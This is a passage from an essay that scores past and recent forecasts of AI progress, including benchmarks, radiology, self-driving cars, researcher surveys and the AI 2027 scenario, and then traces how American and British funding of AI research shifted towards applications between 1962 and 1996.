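| Cybench: computer security contests | 35% | 62% | 82% |
| OSWorld: simple tasks on a computer | 24.5% | 60% | 72.6% |
| FrontierMath: very hard mathematics | 2% | 40% | 40.7% |
| Yearly revenue rate of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI | $4.7 billion | $16 billion | $30.4 billion |
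| Americans who call technology the country's main problem | about 0.4% | 2% | 0.6% |

Some of the starting values are misleadingly low, because OpenAI's o3 model raised the top scores to 24% on FrontierMath and 71.7% on SWE-bench Verified while people were still answering. Even so, the median forecasts were good. The forecasters overestimated scores on only one benchmark, SWE-bench Verified, possibly because some of its problems were faulty. In February 2026 an OpenAI audit found that about 82 of its 500 problems had tests that reject correct solutions, so a system that gave only correct solutions could have scored no more than about 84%.

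Epoch AI's results cast doubt on the previous section's suggestion that forecasts of milestones might settle who is right about general AI. People who expected HLMI by 2030 predicted the benchmarks about as well as people who expected it later, so a year of test scores could not show which group was right. Someone can predict every score correctly and still think the scores have little to do with general AI.

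### Jobs

At a conference in Toronto in 2016, Geoffrey Hinton said that people should stop training radiologists. He thought it obvious that neural networks would outperform radiologists within five years, though it might take ten. In 2025, American hospitals offered a record 1,208 training posts in diagnostic radiology, according to Mousa's *AI Isn't Replacing Radiologists*. Hinton told the *New York Times* that year that he had spoken too broadly and had meant only image analysis, and he thought he had been wrong about the timing but not the direction.

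Software matched specialists on some kinds of scan within a few years. But Hinton's forecast was only about reading scans, although he had given career advice about the whole job. Radiologists also have to decide which scan a patient needs, discuss the results with other doctors and take responsibility for mistakes.

Forecasts about self-driving cars were further off. In 2016 Elon Musk, who runs Tesla, said that one of its cars would drive itself from Los Angeles to New York by the end of 2017. In 2019 he said he expected a million Tesla robotaxis on the road the following year. John Zimmer, president of the ride-hailing company Lyft, wrote in 2016 that self-driving cars would provide most of its rides within five years. Waymo, Google's sister company, opened a driverless service to the public in 2020, but only in part of Phoenix. By 2025 it was selling more than 250,000 rides a week in a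 few cities. Tesla began its own service in Austin that year, with an employee in each car.

These forecasters made something like the first-step fallacy. A car that can handle 99% of journeys still needs a driver, because the other 1% involve situations that engineers have rarely seen. Waymo's success suggests that the forecasters were right about what machines could eventually do, but underestimated how long it would take them to do it reliably almost everywhere.

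Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, made a more accurate forecast about programming. In March 2025 he said that AI would be writing 90% of code in three to six months, and essentially all of it in twelve. The deadline for 90% passed in September 2025. He did not say whose code he meant, so the most favourable test is his own company. Anthropic's *When AI Builds Itself* (2026) reports that Claude wrote over 80% of the code the company merged into its products and systems in May 2026.

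Assuming that Anthropic would have announced reaching 90%, the milestone Amodei forecast within six months was going to take at least fourteen. That is at least 2.3 times as long as he forecast, a large proportional error. But according to the same document, the share of code written by AI was in the low single digits before February 2025, so anyone who dismissed his forecast and expected, say, 20% by mid-2026 would have been much further off. Anthropic also produced the figure itself, and a company can have a machine write most of its code while people still decide what to build and whether it works.

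Forecasts about AI in use have tended to be too optimistic, but revenue is the main exception. Epoch AI's forecasters, who were about as enthusiastic as any group it could have found, guessed half the true figure. Part of the error came from an out-of-date starting value, since the three companies were already earning about $6.4 billion a year by the end of 2024. But many respondents expected revenue to double or triple, and even tripling from that rate would have brought it only to $19.2 billion. Ajeya Cotra, a researcher who came third in the survey, reported on her blog Planned Obsolescence that her revenue forecast was also much too low, although her benchmark forecasts were somewhat too high.

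Whether a computer can check the work may matter most. Developers can let a model attempt a programming exercise thousands of times and train it on the attempts that pass. They cannot do this with treating patients or driving among cyclists. Redwood Research's *AIs can now often do massive easy-to-verify SWE tasks* describes a related forecasting error. Its author had expected models to manage easily checked programming tasks about four times as long as those they managed in a standard set of tests, but the true ratio seems to be about 20. On tasks picked at random from AI companies' work, however, models do two or three times worse than on the standard set.

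### Surveys of AI researchers

The longest series of comparable forecasts comes from AI Impacts' survey of AI researchers. *Nem csak a techcégek lázadói félnek* (2026), an article on the Hungarian financial site Portfolio, gives the forecast dates for high-level machine intelligence (HLMI) from all four rounds. The table adds the dates by which the same researchers saw a 50% chance that machines could do every occupation.

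| Survey | 50% chance of HLMI | Years away | 50% chance of automating all occupations |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2016 | 2061 | 45 | late 2130s |
| 2022 | 2059 | 37 | 2164 |
| 2023 | 2047 | 24 | 2116 |
| December 2024 | 2042 | 18 | 2098 |

AI Impacts published the last round in September 2026, more than 18 months after respondents answered. Other summaries give dates that differ by a few years. The 2016 survey's date is 2058 in the study that compared it with a 2019 survey, and the 2022 survey's date is 2060 in VentureBeat's *Survey says there’s a 50% chance AI beats humans at all tasks*. The 2019 survey doesn't belong in the table because, as AI Impacts points out, it used a different definition of HLMI.

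Between 2016 and 2024 the forecast date moved 19 years closer. Nobody knows whether the later respondents are right, but if they are, the earlier ones were too pessimistic by that much, whereas Good was too optimistic. AI Impacts also changed its sample, drawing respondents from two leading conferences in 2022 and from six publication venues in 2023. The date moved most between those two surveys, a period in which OpenAI also released ChatGPT.

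For the latest round, AI Impacts wrote to 19,874 addresses and analysed 1,580 replies. Its researchers think people at the leading AI companies are probably underrepresented, because those companies now publish less. People who had seen unreleased models might well have given earlier dates.

The last column of the table is very strange. In the latest round, the researchers put the date when machines could do every occupation 56 years after the date for HLMI. AI Impacts' *2023 Expert Survey on Progress in AI* (2023) defines HLMI as covering every task, and an occupation is made up of tasks, so machines that reached HLMI could do every occupation too. Both questions are about what machines could do, not what employers or governments would allow, so slow adoption should not account for the gap.

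The researchers say they do not know why the gap is so large. Perhaps "task" makes people think of something short and well defined, while "occupation" makes them think of a particular surgeon or teacher. The gap narrowed from 105 years in 2022 to 69 in 2023, so respondents have become less inconsistent, but a reader could still honestly quote either 2098 to argue that experts expect a long wait or 2042 to argue that they expect a short one.

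The form of the question also varies. AI Impacts asks some respondents for the year in which the chance will reach 10%, 50% and 90%, and others for the chance within 10, 20 and 50 years. Analysts then fit a curve to each person's three points and combine the curves. *How should we analyse survey forecasts of AI timelines?* (Adamczewski, 2024) examines the judgement this involves. The published dates come from averaging everyone's probabilities. Suppose three researchers put the chance of HLMI by 2042 at 95%, 45% and 10%. The average is 50%, so the published date would be 2042, although two of the three think HLMI will probably take longer. Using the median probability instead would give a later date.

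None of the HLMI dates can be scored yet, but the surveys also asked about smaller milestones. In 2016 the researchers gave 2026 as the date for a machine that could write a high-school essay that would get high marks, and ChatGPT was doing this by about the end of 2022. In 2023 they expected it to be 27 years before a machine could solve a problem such as those on the Millennium Prize list, which includes the Riemann hypothesis. Alpöge and Claude solved such a problem after three years. The forecast was about a machine, and Alpöge chose the approach, so a strict judge could say that the forecast remains open, though it is hard to believe that it will remain so until 2050.

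### Other surveys and prediction sites

The Forecasting Research Institute's panel is more cautious. In spring 2026 its median expert put general AI at 2050, assuming it arrives before 2100, and the median superforecaster, someone with an outstanding record of predicting world events, put it at 2047. The panel gave an 80% chance that general AI would arrive before 2100. The overall chance by 2050 is therefore only about 40% (80% × 50%), and the panel would consider general AI more likely than not only by a later date. However, the institute's definition is demanding, since it requires a system to outperform nine out of ten professionals in every mainly non-physical occupation.

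The panel's figures also need careful reading because some are predictions of what other panellists will conclude. The institute had to correct its launch report, *Introducing LEAP*, after readers pointed out that it had presented these predictions as the panellists' own probabilities. The 80% figure comes from a similar question, about whether most panellists will agree that general AI exists.

In December 2024, the median date for the first general AI system on Metaculus, a website where anyone can enter forecasts, was about 2031. By July 2026 it had moved to October 2032, so the expected wait was still about six years. This looks like the old joke that general AI is always twenty years away, though with a shorter wait. The date is partly a forecast about robots, because the Metaculus test includes assembling a complicated model car from instructions.

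The earliest dates come from a poll of 103 researchers that the news site Cybernews ran in October 2026. According to Playtech's *Cercetătorii avertizează asupra celui mai mare risc al AI*, 22% said general AI already existed, 24% expected it within two years and 19% in three to five. The definition was close to the one used here, a system at least as good as a well-trained person across a wide range of intellectual tasks. Yet 52% said general AI needed a fundamental breakthrough, so some of them must expect one soon, which is a bold forecast. The sample is small, and people who agree to such polls may not be typical.

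### Musk and *AI 2027*

Musk has forecast machines smarter than people at least four times. In 2020 he told the *New York Times* that AI would be vastly smarter than humans in less than five years. In 2022 he said he would be surprised if general AI had not arrived by 2029. In March 2024 he wrote that AI would probably be smarter than any single human the following year, and in January 2026 he expected this by the end of 2026, or 2027 at the latest. The 2020 and 2024 forecasts, which both pointed to 2025, failed unless they are judged by a much looser standard than his wording suggests. His 2022 forecast was more cautious than the others, so his dates have not moved steadily later.

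The most carefully scored recent forecast is *AI 2027*, a detailed scenario published in April 2025 by the AI Futures Project, a small non-profit research group. In it, AI systems take over programming and then AI research during 2027, and superintelligence follows within the year. Co-author Eli Lifland explained in AXRP's *Eli Lifland on AI 2027* (2026) that the timing matched lead author Daniel Kokotajlo's median forecast when they began writing. By publication, Kokotajlo's median had moved to 2028.

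AI Futures Project's *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* (2026) estimated how fast events were moving relative to the scenario for each measurable prediction. The scenario had OpenAI's fictional counterpart reach a valuation of $500 billion in June 2025, two months after publication. OpenAI reached that valuation in October, six months after publication, so on a simple count its valuation rose at a third of the predicted pace. Its annualised revenue reached about $20 billion by the end of the year, slightly more than the $18 billion in the scenario.

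Averaged across categories, progress ran at about 65% of the pace *AI 2027* predicted. Giving each prediction equal weight raised this to 75%, but seven of the fifteen predictions were about computing power, and the group preferred the lower figure. Its later estimate of the overall pace was also about 75%. At 65%, the scenario's rapid advance to superintelligence would come between late 2027 and mid-2029. It is therefore fair to call *AI 2027* too optimistic about speed, though its error was much smaller than Simon's.

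The group has since moved its forecasts later and then earlier again. In December 2025, AI Futures Project's *AI Futures Model* (2025) put the full automation of programming three to five years later than its previous model had. HotNews.ro's *Expertul în AI care a făcut o previziune sumbră* (2026) gave the new date for superintelligence as 2034 and quoted Kokotajlo as saying that things were going somewhat slower than in the scenario. By April, Kokotajlo had moved his median for automated programming from late 2029 to mid-2028, according to AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026).

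In November 2026 the group shifted its forecasts much further. METR, a non-profit that measures what AI systems can do, had estimated that Anthropic was making progress at about twice its historical rate, and that AI accounted for perhaps 80% of the acceleration. In *Quickly, There's No Time*, TheZvi quotes Lifland as moving his median forecast from about 2030 to 2027 for an AI system that could take over AI research. He said that if METR was right, this acceleration was five months ahead of *AI 2027*. The group's forecasters gave chances of between 35% and 65% that a system able to do all white-collar work would exist before 2028.

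Lifland's median had moved by about three years, largely because of one report about one company. METR also said it would not be surprised if the true rate were anywhere from 1.3 to 3 times the historical one, and at 1.3 times there would be much less reason to revise forecasts. TheZvi, who also thinks superintelligence in 2027 is a realistic possibility, put the chance of an AI system taking over AI research that year at somewhat under 50%, and suspected some people were overreacting. The revision still counts against treating the retreat of January 2026 as proof that short forecasts were hype.

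### Are the laboratories' dates fund-raising talk?

The heads of AI laboratories need enormous sums from investors, and an investor who expects general AI in three years will pay more for a share of a laboratory than one who expects it in thirty. Laboratory heads also lose little when their dates prove wrong, because they can give investors a date without promising to meet it. In October 2025, for example, Sam Altman said OpenAI had an internal goal of an automated AI researcher by March 2028 but might completely fail to reach it, according to HotNews.ro.

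Before GPT-5's release in August 2025, Altman also promoted it as comparable to an expert with a doctorate in any subject. Many users found it disappointing. Lovely's *Neomajni pesimisti napovedujejo pogubo*, a translated *MIT Technology Review* article, quotes Sriram Krishnan, a White House adviser on AI, as saying that events had effectively disproved the idea of imminent general AI. This was a poor inference, because GPT-5 had set benchmark records despite disappointing users, and a bad product launch reveals little about the next two years of research. But the episode is good evidence that Altman oversells his products, and there is no obvious reason why he would be more careful when forecasting dates.

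The best reply to the charge that financial interests drive these forecasts is that several people held similar views before they had anything to sell, or after they had given it up. In 2009, the year before he helped to found DeepMind, Shane Legg published an estimate centred on the late 2020s. Musk gave his 2020 forecast three years before he started an AI company, although he was already selling cars on the promise that they would drive themselves. Hinton left Google in 2023 to speak freely about the dangers of AI, and then estimated that general AI might be 5 to 20 years away. Kokotajlo resigned from OpenAI in 2024 and refused to sign an agreement not to criticise it, although he expected this to cost him shares that made up most of his family's wealth.

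These people are not fully independent of the laboratories or of one another. Many of them know each other, some have worked at the same companies, and non-profits that study the dangers of AI raise money more easily when the danger seems close. Astral Codex Ten's *My AI Opinions* gives a 25% chance by 2027 and a 50% chance by 2034 of an AI system that could do 90% of knowledge jobs, but Scott Alexander, who wrote it, also helped write *AI 2027*. The AI Impacts surveys cover a broader group of researchers, who have moved their dates in the same direction as the laboratories, though their latest median is still 2042 for HLMI, a stricter standard.

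Fund-raising cannot explain why so many people expect general AI fairly soon, but it may explain why some companies' forecasts are earlier than everyone else's. In March 2025 Anthropic told the US government that it expected "powerful AI", with abilities matching those of Nobel Prize winners in most fields, by late 2026 or early 2027. Redwood Research's *What's up with Anthropic predicting AGI by early 2027?* put the chance of this at around 6%. Redwood's researchers take the prospect of powerful AI very seriously, so their doubts were about the date. They give Anthropic some credit for naming a date, but complain that it defined its prediction loosely and made no forecasts of intermediate steps, which would have let outsiders check its judgement earlier.

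## How public funding moved towards applications, 1962 to 1996

From the 1960s through the 1990s, most American support for AI research came from one military agency, ARPA, which was renamed DARPA in 1972. The same sequence occurred several times in that period. Researchers made large promises, someone reviewed the results, and the funder then asked for things it could use, which usually meant narrower projects. This sequence explains well what happened to machine translation, and fairly well what happened to British AI. It doesn't explain the Mansfield Amendment of 1969, which came out of the politics of the Vietnam War and would probably have passed even if no AI researcher had ever predicted when general AI would arrive.

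### A few laboratories with broad freedom

Early AI research was cheap. McCarthy and Minsky started MIT's AI project on a spoken agreement with the head of a military-funded electronics laboratory. He gave them a room, two programmers, a secretary and a keypunch machine, and in return they supervised some of the laboratory's mathematics students.

In 1962 ARPA set up its Information Processing Techniques Office under Licklider, which funded computing research on a much larger scale than before. The office paid for MIT's Project MAC, which worked on time-sharing, a way for many people to use one computer at once. According to *Developments in Artificial Intelligence*, about a third of the project's $2.3 million a year, or roughly $770,000, went to AI, and this money came with few specific objectives. The office also supported Carnegie, Stanford after McCarthy moved there in 1963, and the Stanford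 Research Institute from 1966. At least nine other universities formed a second tier of recipients. Newell, whose group at Carnegie had previously relied on the Air Force and the Navy, said in 1984 that nothing like this "had been in our wildest imaginings".

The office treated language, vision, theorem proving and problem solving as parts of one field, so ideas could move easily between them. The laboratories also trained more and more graduate students. But this freedom depended on a few office directors, and on Congress not closely questioning what the military got for its money.

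### Machine translation and the ALPAC report

Machine translation was held to account first because it had a customer who could judge the results. By 1963 the Defense Department, the National Science Foundation and the CIA had been funding it for about a decade, and they asked the National Academy of Sciences for advice. The academy set up the Automatic Language Processing Advisory Committee (ALPAC) in 1964. Its chairman was John Pierce, who had asked Minsky in 1961 how long he would have to wait. Two of its members, Oettinger and David Hays, had worked on machine translation and become disillusioned.

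ALPAC's *Language and Machines* (1966) gave two possible grounds for funding machine translation research. The research could be intellectually challenging and broadly relevant to the agency's mission, or it could promise to cut costs or meet a practical need fairly soon. The committee decided that agencies had provided most of the money on practical grounds, so it examined the government's need for translations and found no shortage of translators. Few government translators left their jobs, although they earned an average of about $6,850 a year, against a median of $9,000 for government scientists. Some 500 translators were looking for work through the employment office in Washington. The committee also found that a scientist could learn to read Russian in his own field in 200 hours or less.

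Machine translation also compared badly with human translation, according to *ALPAC* (Hutchins, 1996), a summary of the report and its effects. Documents that the Air Force sent to outside translators took at least 65 days to come back, but those that went through its machine translation system took 109, mostly because people had to correct and produce the final text. Readers needed about twice as long for uncorrected machine output as for human translations. The committee calculated that a human translator was cheaper for any document with more than 20 readers.

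The ALPAC report also printed samples from four systems of the time beside sentences that Georgetown University and IBM had translated by machine in a 1954 demonstration. The older translations read better. Hutchins considers the comparison unfair, since the demonstration system handled only a small set of chosen sentences, while the later ones took general scientific text. He has a point about the later systems, but the comparison also shows, as ALPAC intended, how misleading the demonstration had been.

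ALPAC put the government's spending at $20 million over ten years. Hutchins thinks the true figure for American research on machine translation was nearer $12–13 million, because ALPAC's total included foreign research, some linguistics only loosely related to translation, and probably a lot of computer equipment.

The committee wanted some research on language and computers to continue. The National Research Council's *Recommendations* (1966) begins with support for computational linguistics, the use of computers to study language. Hutchins overlooks this recommendation, listing only nine practical ones, such as speeding up human translation, and concluding that none of them supported any kind of language processing. In a later supplement, Pierce suggested spending $2.5–3 million a year on computational linguistics, at four or five centres. Even by ALPAC's own count, that was more per year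 than the government had been spending on machine translation. Pierce wrote the supplement because reviewers at the academy feared that officials who read only the main report would cut the basic research as well.

According to Hutchins, the report ended substantial American funding of machine translation for about twenty years, and researchers learned to keep quiet about their interest in the subject. The decline had already begun by then, as projects at the universities of Washington and Michigan ended in 1962 and Harvard's ended in 1964. A few projects outlived the report. Nelson (1967), in *Science*, counted the University of Texas, Georgetown and the CIA among the few institutions still working on the problem, and the Texas project lasted until 1975.

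### Congress asks for military relevance

In 1969 Lawrence Roberts became head of ARPA's computing office and organised its AI work into a formal programme with subprogrammes and its own budget line. This was tidier, but it also gave officials and members of Congress a distinct programme to question.

That November Congress passed the Mansfield Amendment as part of the law authorising defence spending for 1970. Many Americans worried about the military's influence on university science, and the amendment limited the Defense Department to basic research of "direct and apparent" use to specific military functions. Congress softened the wording a year later, but Roberts and his successors now had to defend AI research as useful to the military in the near term. Some members of Congress had asked why the Pentagon was paying for programs that played chess and checkers.

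The amendment did not cut off the main laboratories. *Developments in Artificial Intelligence* reports that funding for MIT, Carnegie Mellon and Stanford did not "even diminish much", though ARPA asked for more interim reports and more tangible results. Researchers felt constrained, with some reason, since a programme can lose much of its freedom without losing money. This is one reason why people who lived through the early 1970s describe the period differently from people who look up the budgets.

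### Lighthill's case against general AI

Britain had no agency like ARPA. Its Science Research Council was receiving more and more requests to fund AI research, and the group at Edinburgh wanted an expensive American computer. The council's chairman asked Sir James Lighthill, an applied mathematician at Cambridge who had never worked in AI, for an independent opinion. He based his opinion, the *Lighthill Report* (1973), on two months of reading, conversations and letters.

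Lighthill divided the field into three categories. Category A was advanced automation, such as machines that read print or assemble products. Category C was the use of computers to study the brain and nervous system. Category B lay between them, and the letter stood for both "bridge" and "building robots". He used "robot" to mean any device or program that imitated human abilities without doing useful work, such as a program that played chess or stacked imaginary blocks. Categories A and C had clear aims and did not depend on each other, so AI made sense as a single field only if category B linked them. He thought it had failed to link them.

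His main technical argument was that the combinatorial explosion, familiar from chess, also made general methods fail as a program's store of knowledge grew. The programs that succeeded had a great deal of human knowledge about one subject built into them. His best example was DENDRAL, which relied on detailed information about how molecules break up in a mass spectrometer. Chess programs had reached only the level of a good county club player, and even that was largely because they used people's judgement of what makes a position strong. He wrote that a general-purpose program "seems as remote as ever".

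Optimistic forecasts contributed to this verdict. Lighthill reports that respected scientists wrote to him saying an all-purpose machine intelligence with human-scale knowledge was possible in the 1980s, and that machines might be cleverer than people by 2000. He answered that if people were still making such predictions in 1972, it was wise to check how earlier ones had turned out. This is about the most direct evidence there is that over-optimism damaged the field's reputation with a funder, though nobody can say how much weaker his criticism would have been without the letters.

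Lighthill's predictions were better than his correspondents'. He agreed that highly general systems that learned for themselves and used a large body of knowledge were unrealistic in the 20th century, and none appeared. But he was wrong to think that reading handwriting was "completely out of reach", since banks were using neural networks to read handwritten cheques in the 1990s.

### The replies

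The council printed Lighthill's paper with four responses. Stuart Sutherland, a psychologist at Sussex, proposed that the B in category B should stand for basic research. In his view, its researchers were looking for general principles of intelligent behaviour, whether or not the results could be sold or matched how animals' brains work. He credited them with many of the ideas and programming languages that researchers in the other two categories used.

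Donald Michie, who had founded the Edinburgh group, compared robots to wind tunnels. Engineers build wind tunnels to test theories of aerodynamics, and he argued that aerodynamics, not the building of wind tunnels, links aircraft design to the study of birds. Michie thought AI needed an equivalent theory of intelligence, and admitted that this theory was still primitive. He also complained that Lighthill had not asked leading American researchers for their opinions, and had named them in the acknowledgements only because he had read their work.

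In *Review of "Artificial Intelligence"*, McCarthy objected that Lighthill's three categories left out AI's main scientific business, the study of the structure of information and of problem solving independently of applications and of brains. For example, chess seems to require looking ahead whether the player is made of neurons or transistors. McCarthy also disputed Lighthill's example of automatic aircraft landing, which engineers had made extremely reliable by conventional methods. Their system had radio signals and a clear, straight runway. A machine that had to find a dirt strip by sight, with cows and potholes on it, would need AI.

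But the field was not united against Lighthill. Roger Needham, a Cambridge computer scientist, basically agreed with him and called artificial intelligence "a rather pernicious label" for a mixture of activities. Sutherland defended the research but thought much British work was about seven years behind American work, and advised against spending as much as £1 million on it immediately.

McCarthy also complained that too many papers announced that a computer had done something for the first time but didn't explain how. He called this the "look ma, no hands" disease. He blamed some failed forecasts on researchers who had invented a general scheme, such as the General Problem Solver, and believed that any problem would fit it. He wished they would state their hopes more cautiously. McCarthy lost his own £250 bet that chess programs would do better by 1978.

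Lighthill's classification was the weakest part of his case. He defined category B as work that served neither applications nor brain science directly, which ruled out the possibility that it had a purpose of its own. He was right, however, that general methods were performing poorly, and McCarthy called AI's progress so far "only moderately successful". They disagreed mainly about whether to keep paying for research that might need decades, and no result available in 1972 could have settled that.

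Lighthill made no costed recommendations, but an overview published with the report describes a "massive loss of confidence" in AI, lasting almost a decade, among British academics and at the research council. Research continued, but no one tried again to set up a major programme until a review meeting in September 1982, whose findings led to AI's inclusion in the government's Alvey Programme.

### Heilmeier and the speech programme

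In the United States, Lighthill's report led the Defense Department to set up a panel, which included some prominent AI researchers and raised some of the same questions. Its conclusions reached George Heilmeier, the engineer who ran DARPA from 1975 to 1977. *Developments in Artificial Intelligence* quotes the sociologist James Fleck's view that the two reviews shifted money out of robotics and towards "mission-oriented direct research". This hurt the Stanford Research Institute, which had committed heavily to robots. Saul Amarel, a computer scientist who later headed DARPA's computing office, said of Lighthill's report that "it didn't affect this country". He may be nearly right, since the Mansfield Amendment had been pushing DARPA towards such research for years before the report.

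Heilmeier expected anyone asking for money to answer a set of plain questions, which became known as his catechism. What are you trying to do? How do people do it now? Who will care if you succeed? How much will it cost, how long will it take, and what tests will show progress? A team building a speech recogniser can answer all of these, but someone working out how a machine might represent common sense can't honestly say how long it will take. Pressing them for a date encourages the sort of forecast that had embarrassed the field.

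DARPA ran the Speech Understanding Research programme from 1971 to 1976, with a target set from the start. Roberts wanted a machine that could handle 10,000 words from any speaker, and went ahead against the advice of a National Academy committee chaired by Pierce, who reportedly thought the task impossible. Roberts's advisers reduced the target to 1,000 words. The programme cost about $15 million, and Roberts planned to follow it with five more years of work.

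The dispute over whether the best system had met that target gave DARPA a reason not to continue, but it wasn't the only one. Licklider later said that the project had met its main objectives but had not produced "a conspicuously good demonstrable device". If he was right, meeting a forecast was not enough to secure further funding from an agency that wanted something to show. In 1985 the computer scientist Mark Stefik concluded instead that DARPA had imposed short-term goals on a field that was not ready for them. Marvin Denicoff of the Office of Naval Research valued the work enough to persuade DARPA's computing office to pay for a study of what the teams had learned.

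### Expert systems and Lisp machines

Expert systems gave funders the practical applications they had been asking for. After DENDRAL, the most influential early expert system was MYCIN, which Stanford researchers developed between 1972 and 1980 to help doctors diagnose blood infections. Its builders kept the medical rules separate from the part of the program that applied them, so they could remove the rules and keep the rest as a "shell", which they called EMYCIN, for "Empty MYCIN". Such shells were fairly general. A company could fill one with its own rules about faulty pumps or loan applications, though each finished system was narrow.

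Companies bought expert-system shells partly to preserve the knowledge of experienced employees before they retired or lost their jobs. Many firms reported good returns, while others found that the systems were brittle, as McCarthy had argued. If a bank changes its lending policy, an expert system gives wrong answers until somebody rewrites its rules. In 1985 Congress's Office of Technology Assessment called expert systems the first real commercial products of about 25 years of AI research. It also thought that overcoming their weaknesses would take "fundamental breakthroughs", which customers were not paying for.

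Many AI researchers programmed in Lisp, a language McCarthy had designed, and several new firms sold very expensive computers, called Lisp machines, built to run it. Ordinary workstations, especially those from Sun Microsystems, improved so fast that customers soon had little reason to buy a specialised machine. The market for Lisp machines collapsed in the late 1980s, and many investors lost money on AI even though the immediate cause was competition from other hardware.

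Expert systems survived as a modest business. *Developments in Artificial Intelligence* cites a 1997 estimate that more than 12,000 stand-alone systems were in use, and puts the North American market at roughly $250 million a year. Some users had switched to calling them knowledge-based systems, because the term "expert system" overstated what they could do.

### The Strategic Computing Program

DARPA announced the Strategic Computing Program in 1983, two years after Japan's Fifth Generation project, and committed $1 billion to it over ten years. The programme was meant to produce an electronic assistant for Air Force pilots, a self-driving vehicle for the Army, and an air-battle management system for the Navy. DARPA hoped that these applications would interest the services in AI and show researchers which basic problems to solve.

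Unlike the Apollo programme, whose engineers could mostly rely on established science, Strategic Computing needed fundamental advances in vision, speech and reasoning to arrive on schedule. About 60% of the money went to industry. Of the 30 main contractors working on software or AI, more than 20 were established defence firms. They had trouble meeting the milestones of the largest projects, sometimes because the AI did not work well enough and sometimes because they could not fit it into a larger system.

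Federal spending on AI nevertheless grew very quickly. The table gives the figures from *Developments in Artificial Intelligence* in millions of dollars. Strategic Computing's share is the difference between two sets of totals.

| Year | Basic | Applied, outside Strategic Computing | Strategic Computing | Total | Applied share |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1984 | 44.1 | 12.5 | 49 | 105.6 | 58% |
| 1985 | 63.1 | 31 | 63 | 157.1 | 60% |
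| 1986 | 81.5 | 54.5 | 116 | 252 | 68% |
| 1987 | 85.5 | 79.5 | 92 | 257 | 67% |
| 1988 | 86 | 73 | 115 | 274 | 69% |

Funding for applied research tripled, from $61.5 million to $188 million, and its share of the total rose by 11 percentage points. Funding for basic research also nearly doubled. American consumer prices rose by about 14% over the period, so that increase was about 70% after inflation.

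### Starved or never better funded?

Total funding for basic AI research was higher than ever, but researchers who depended on DARPA had reason to feel short of money. DARPA's spending on basic AI research rose from $21.6 million in 1984 to $44 million in 1987, then fell 18% to $36 million in 1988. Over the whole period, basic research fell from 28% of DARPA's AI spending to 19%. More than half of the national increase in basic research came from civilian agencies, whose contribution grew from $12 million to $35 million. A laboratory with few civilian grants would have received little of that money.

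More people were also competing for funds, so funding per researcher probably rose less than the total. Even a well-funded group could resent a contract that required a working vehicle by a certain date.

In the official figures, all of Strategic Computing counts as applied, although it also paid for some research that most people would call basic. *Developments in Artificial Intelligence* warns that such labels are "somewhat arbitrary and subject to political influence". After the Mansfield Amendment, for example, a DARPA manager had good reason to describe a project as applied. The next table shows how the applied share changes if some of Strategic Computing's AI money is counted as basic research.

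| Part of Strategic Computing that was really basic | Applied share, 1984 | Applied share, 1988 |
|---|---|---|
| None, as in the official figures | 58% | 69% |
| A quarter | 47% | 58% |
| Half | 35% | 48% |
| All | 12% | 27% |

The labels are therefore a poor guide to how much of the research was applied in any one year, but they show the trend more reliably. The applied share rises in every row, and spending on applied research outside the programme grew almost sixfold. The trend would disappear only if the programme had become more basic. For example, if none of the programme was basic in 1984 and a quarter was in 1988, the applied share would have been 58% in both years.

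None of these figures separates narrow from general research, so they are only indirect evidence about work on general AI. The Army's vehicle, for example, counted as applied research but needed vision and planning methods that might be useful elsewhere.

### After the boom

Between 1991 and 1996, DARPA's information sciences budget, which paid for its remaining basic research on AI, fell from $35 million to $22 million a year, a drop of 37%, or about 45% after inflation. The budget also covered microelectronics and software technology, so the cut to AI alone may have been larger or smaller. In 1995 DARPA spent roughly $60 million on an applied programme for intelligent systems and software to help military staff make decisions under pressure. In government work on high-performance computing, the emphasis had moved from AI to problems such as weather prediction.

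DARPA got some of the usable results it had wanted. During the Gulf War of 1990–91, the American military used an AI system called DART to plan the movement of troops and supplies. According to the American Association for Artificial Intelligence, a former DARPA director said that DART justified everything the agency had invested in AI. The association had an obvious interest in repeating this claim, but its members could hardly have used the success of a narrow planning tool to ask for more money for general research.

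### When were the AI winters?

McDermott warned of an "AI winter" at the association's annual conference in 1984. In the worst case he described, Strategic Computing would fail within five years, the start-ups would close, and researchers would rename their projects because nobody would pay for anything called AI. Many of the start-ups did close, and some researchers did rename their projects. But federal funding rose by a factor of 2.6 over the four years after his warning and was still increasing in 1988, so the second AI winter affected companies before most government-funded laboratories.

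Historians disagree more about the first winter. Many accounts place it between about 1974 and 1980, after Lighthill's report and during DARPA's turn towards military missions. Machine translation researchers could reasonably date it from 1966, and the historian Thomas Haigh has argued that there was no first winter, because the field as a whole kept growing through the 1970s. British researchers had the strongest case for calling the decade a winter. At MIT, Carnegie Mellon and Stanford, the change after 1969 was at first mainly in what DARPA asked for in return for its funding. Measuring how much money those three lost later in the decade would require yearly figures for each large laboratory, as detailed as the federal ones for 1984 to 1988.

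## The view that pressure for returns holds back general research

Budgets from the 1980s show that money moved towards applied research, but not whether work on general AI suffered. Many people in the field believed that it did. They thought that funders who wanted early returns had drawn researchers away from general intelligence, and that this had delayed general AI. But even if pressure for returns did change what researchers studied, it may not have caused a delay, because general AI might have had to wait for faster computers anyway.

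### Why firms do too little research

The economic case goes back to two RAND Corporation papers, by Richard Nelson in 1959 and Kenneth Arrow in 1962. In *Economic Welfare and the Allocation of Resources for Invention*, Arrow treated research as the production of information and gave three reasons why competing firms will do too little of it.

One reason is risk, since nobody can know beforehand what research will find. People often insure against risk, but a company insured against failed research would have much less reason to make the research succeed. A large company can act as its own insurer by running many projects that are each small compared with its income. Arrow considered this an imperfect solution, and it doesn't help with a project so large that the company can't run many like it.

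Another reason is that whoever pays for a discovery can keep only part of its value, a share that economists call its appropriability. Arrow gave the example of a metal that elaborate tests had shown to resist high heat. A patent might make manufacturers pay to use the metal, but another inventor could take the hint and test related metals without paying. A real example from AI is the Transformer, which Google's researchers published and OpenAI used to build ChatGPT. Selling a discovery privately is also difficult, because buyers cannot judge what the information is worth until they have seen it, and then they no longer need to pay.

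Finally, a discovery costs the same to make whether one firm uses it or a thousand do. Society gains most if everyone can use it for free, but then nobody earns anything by making it.

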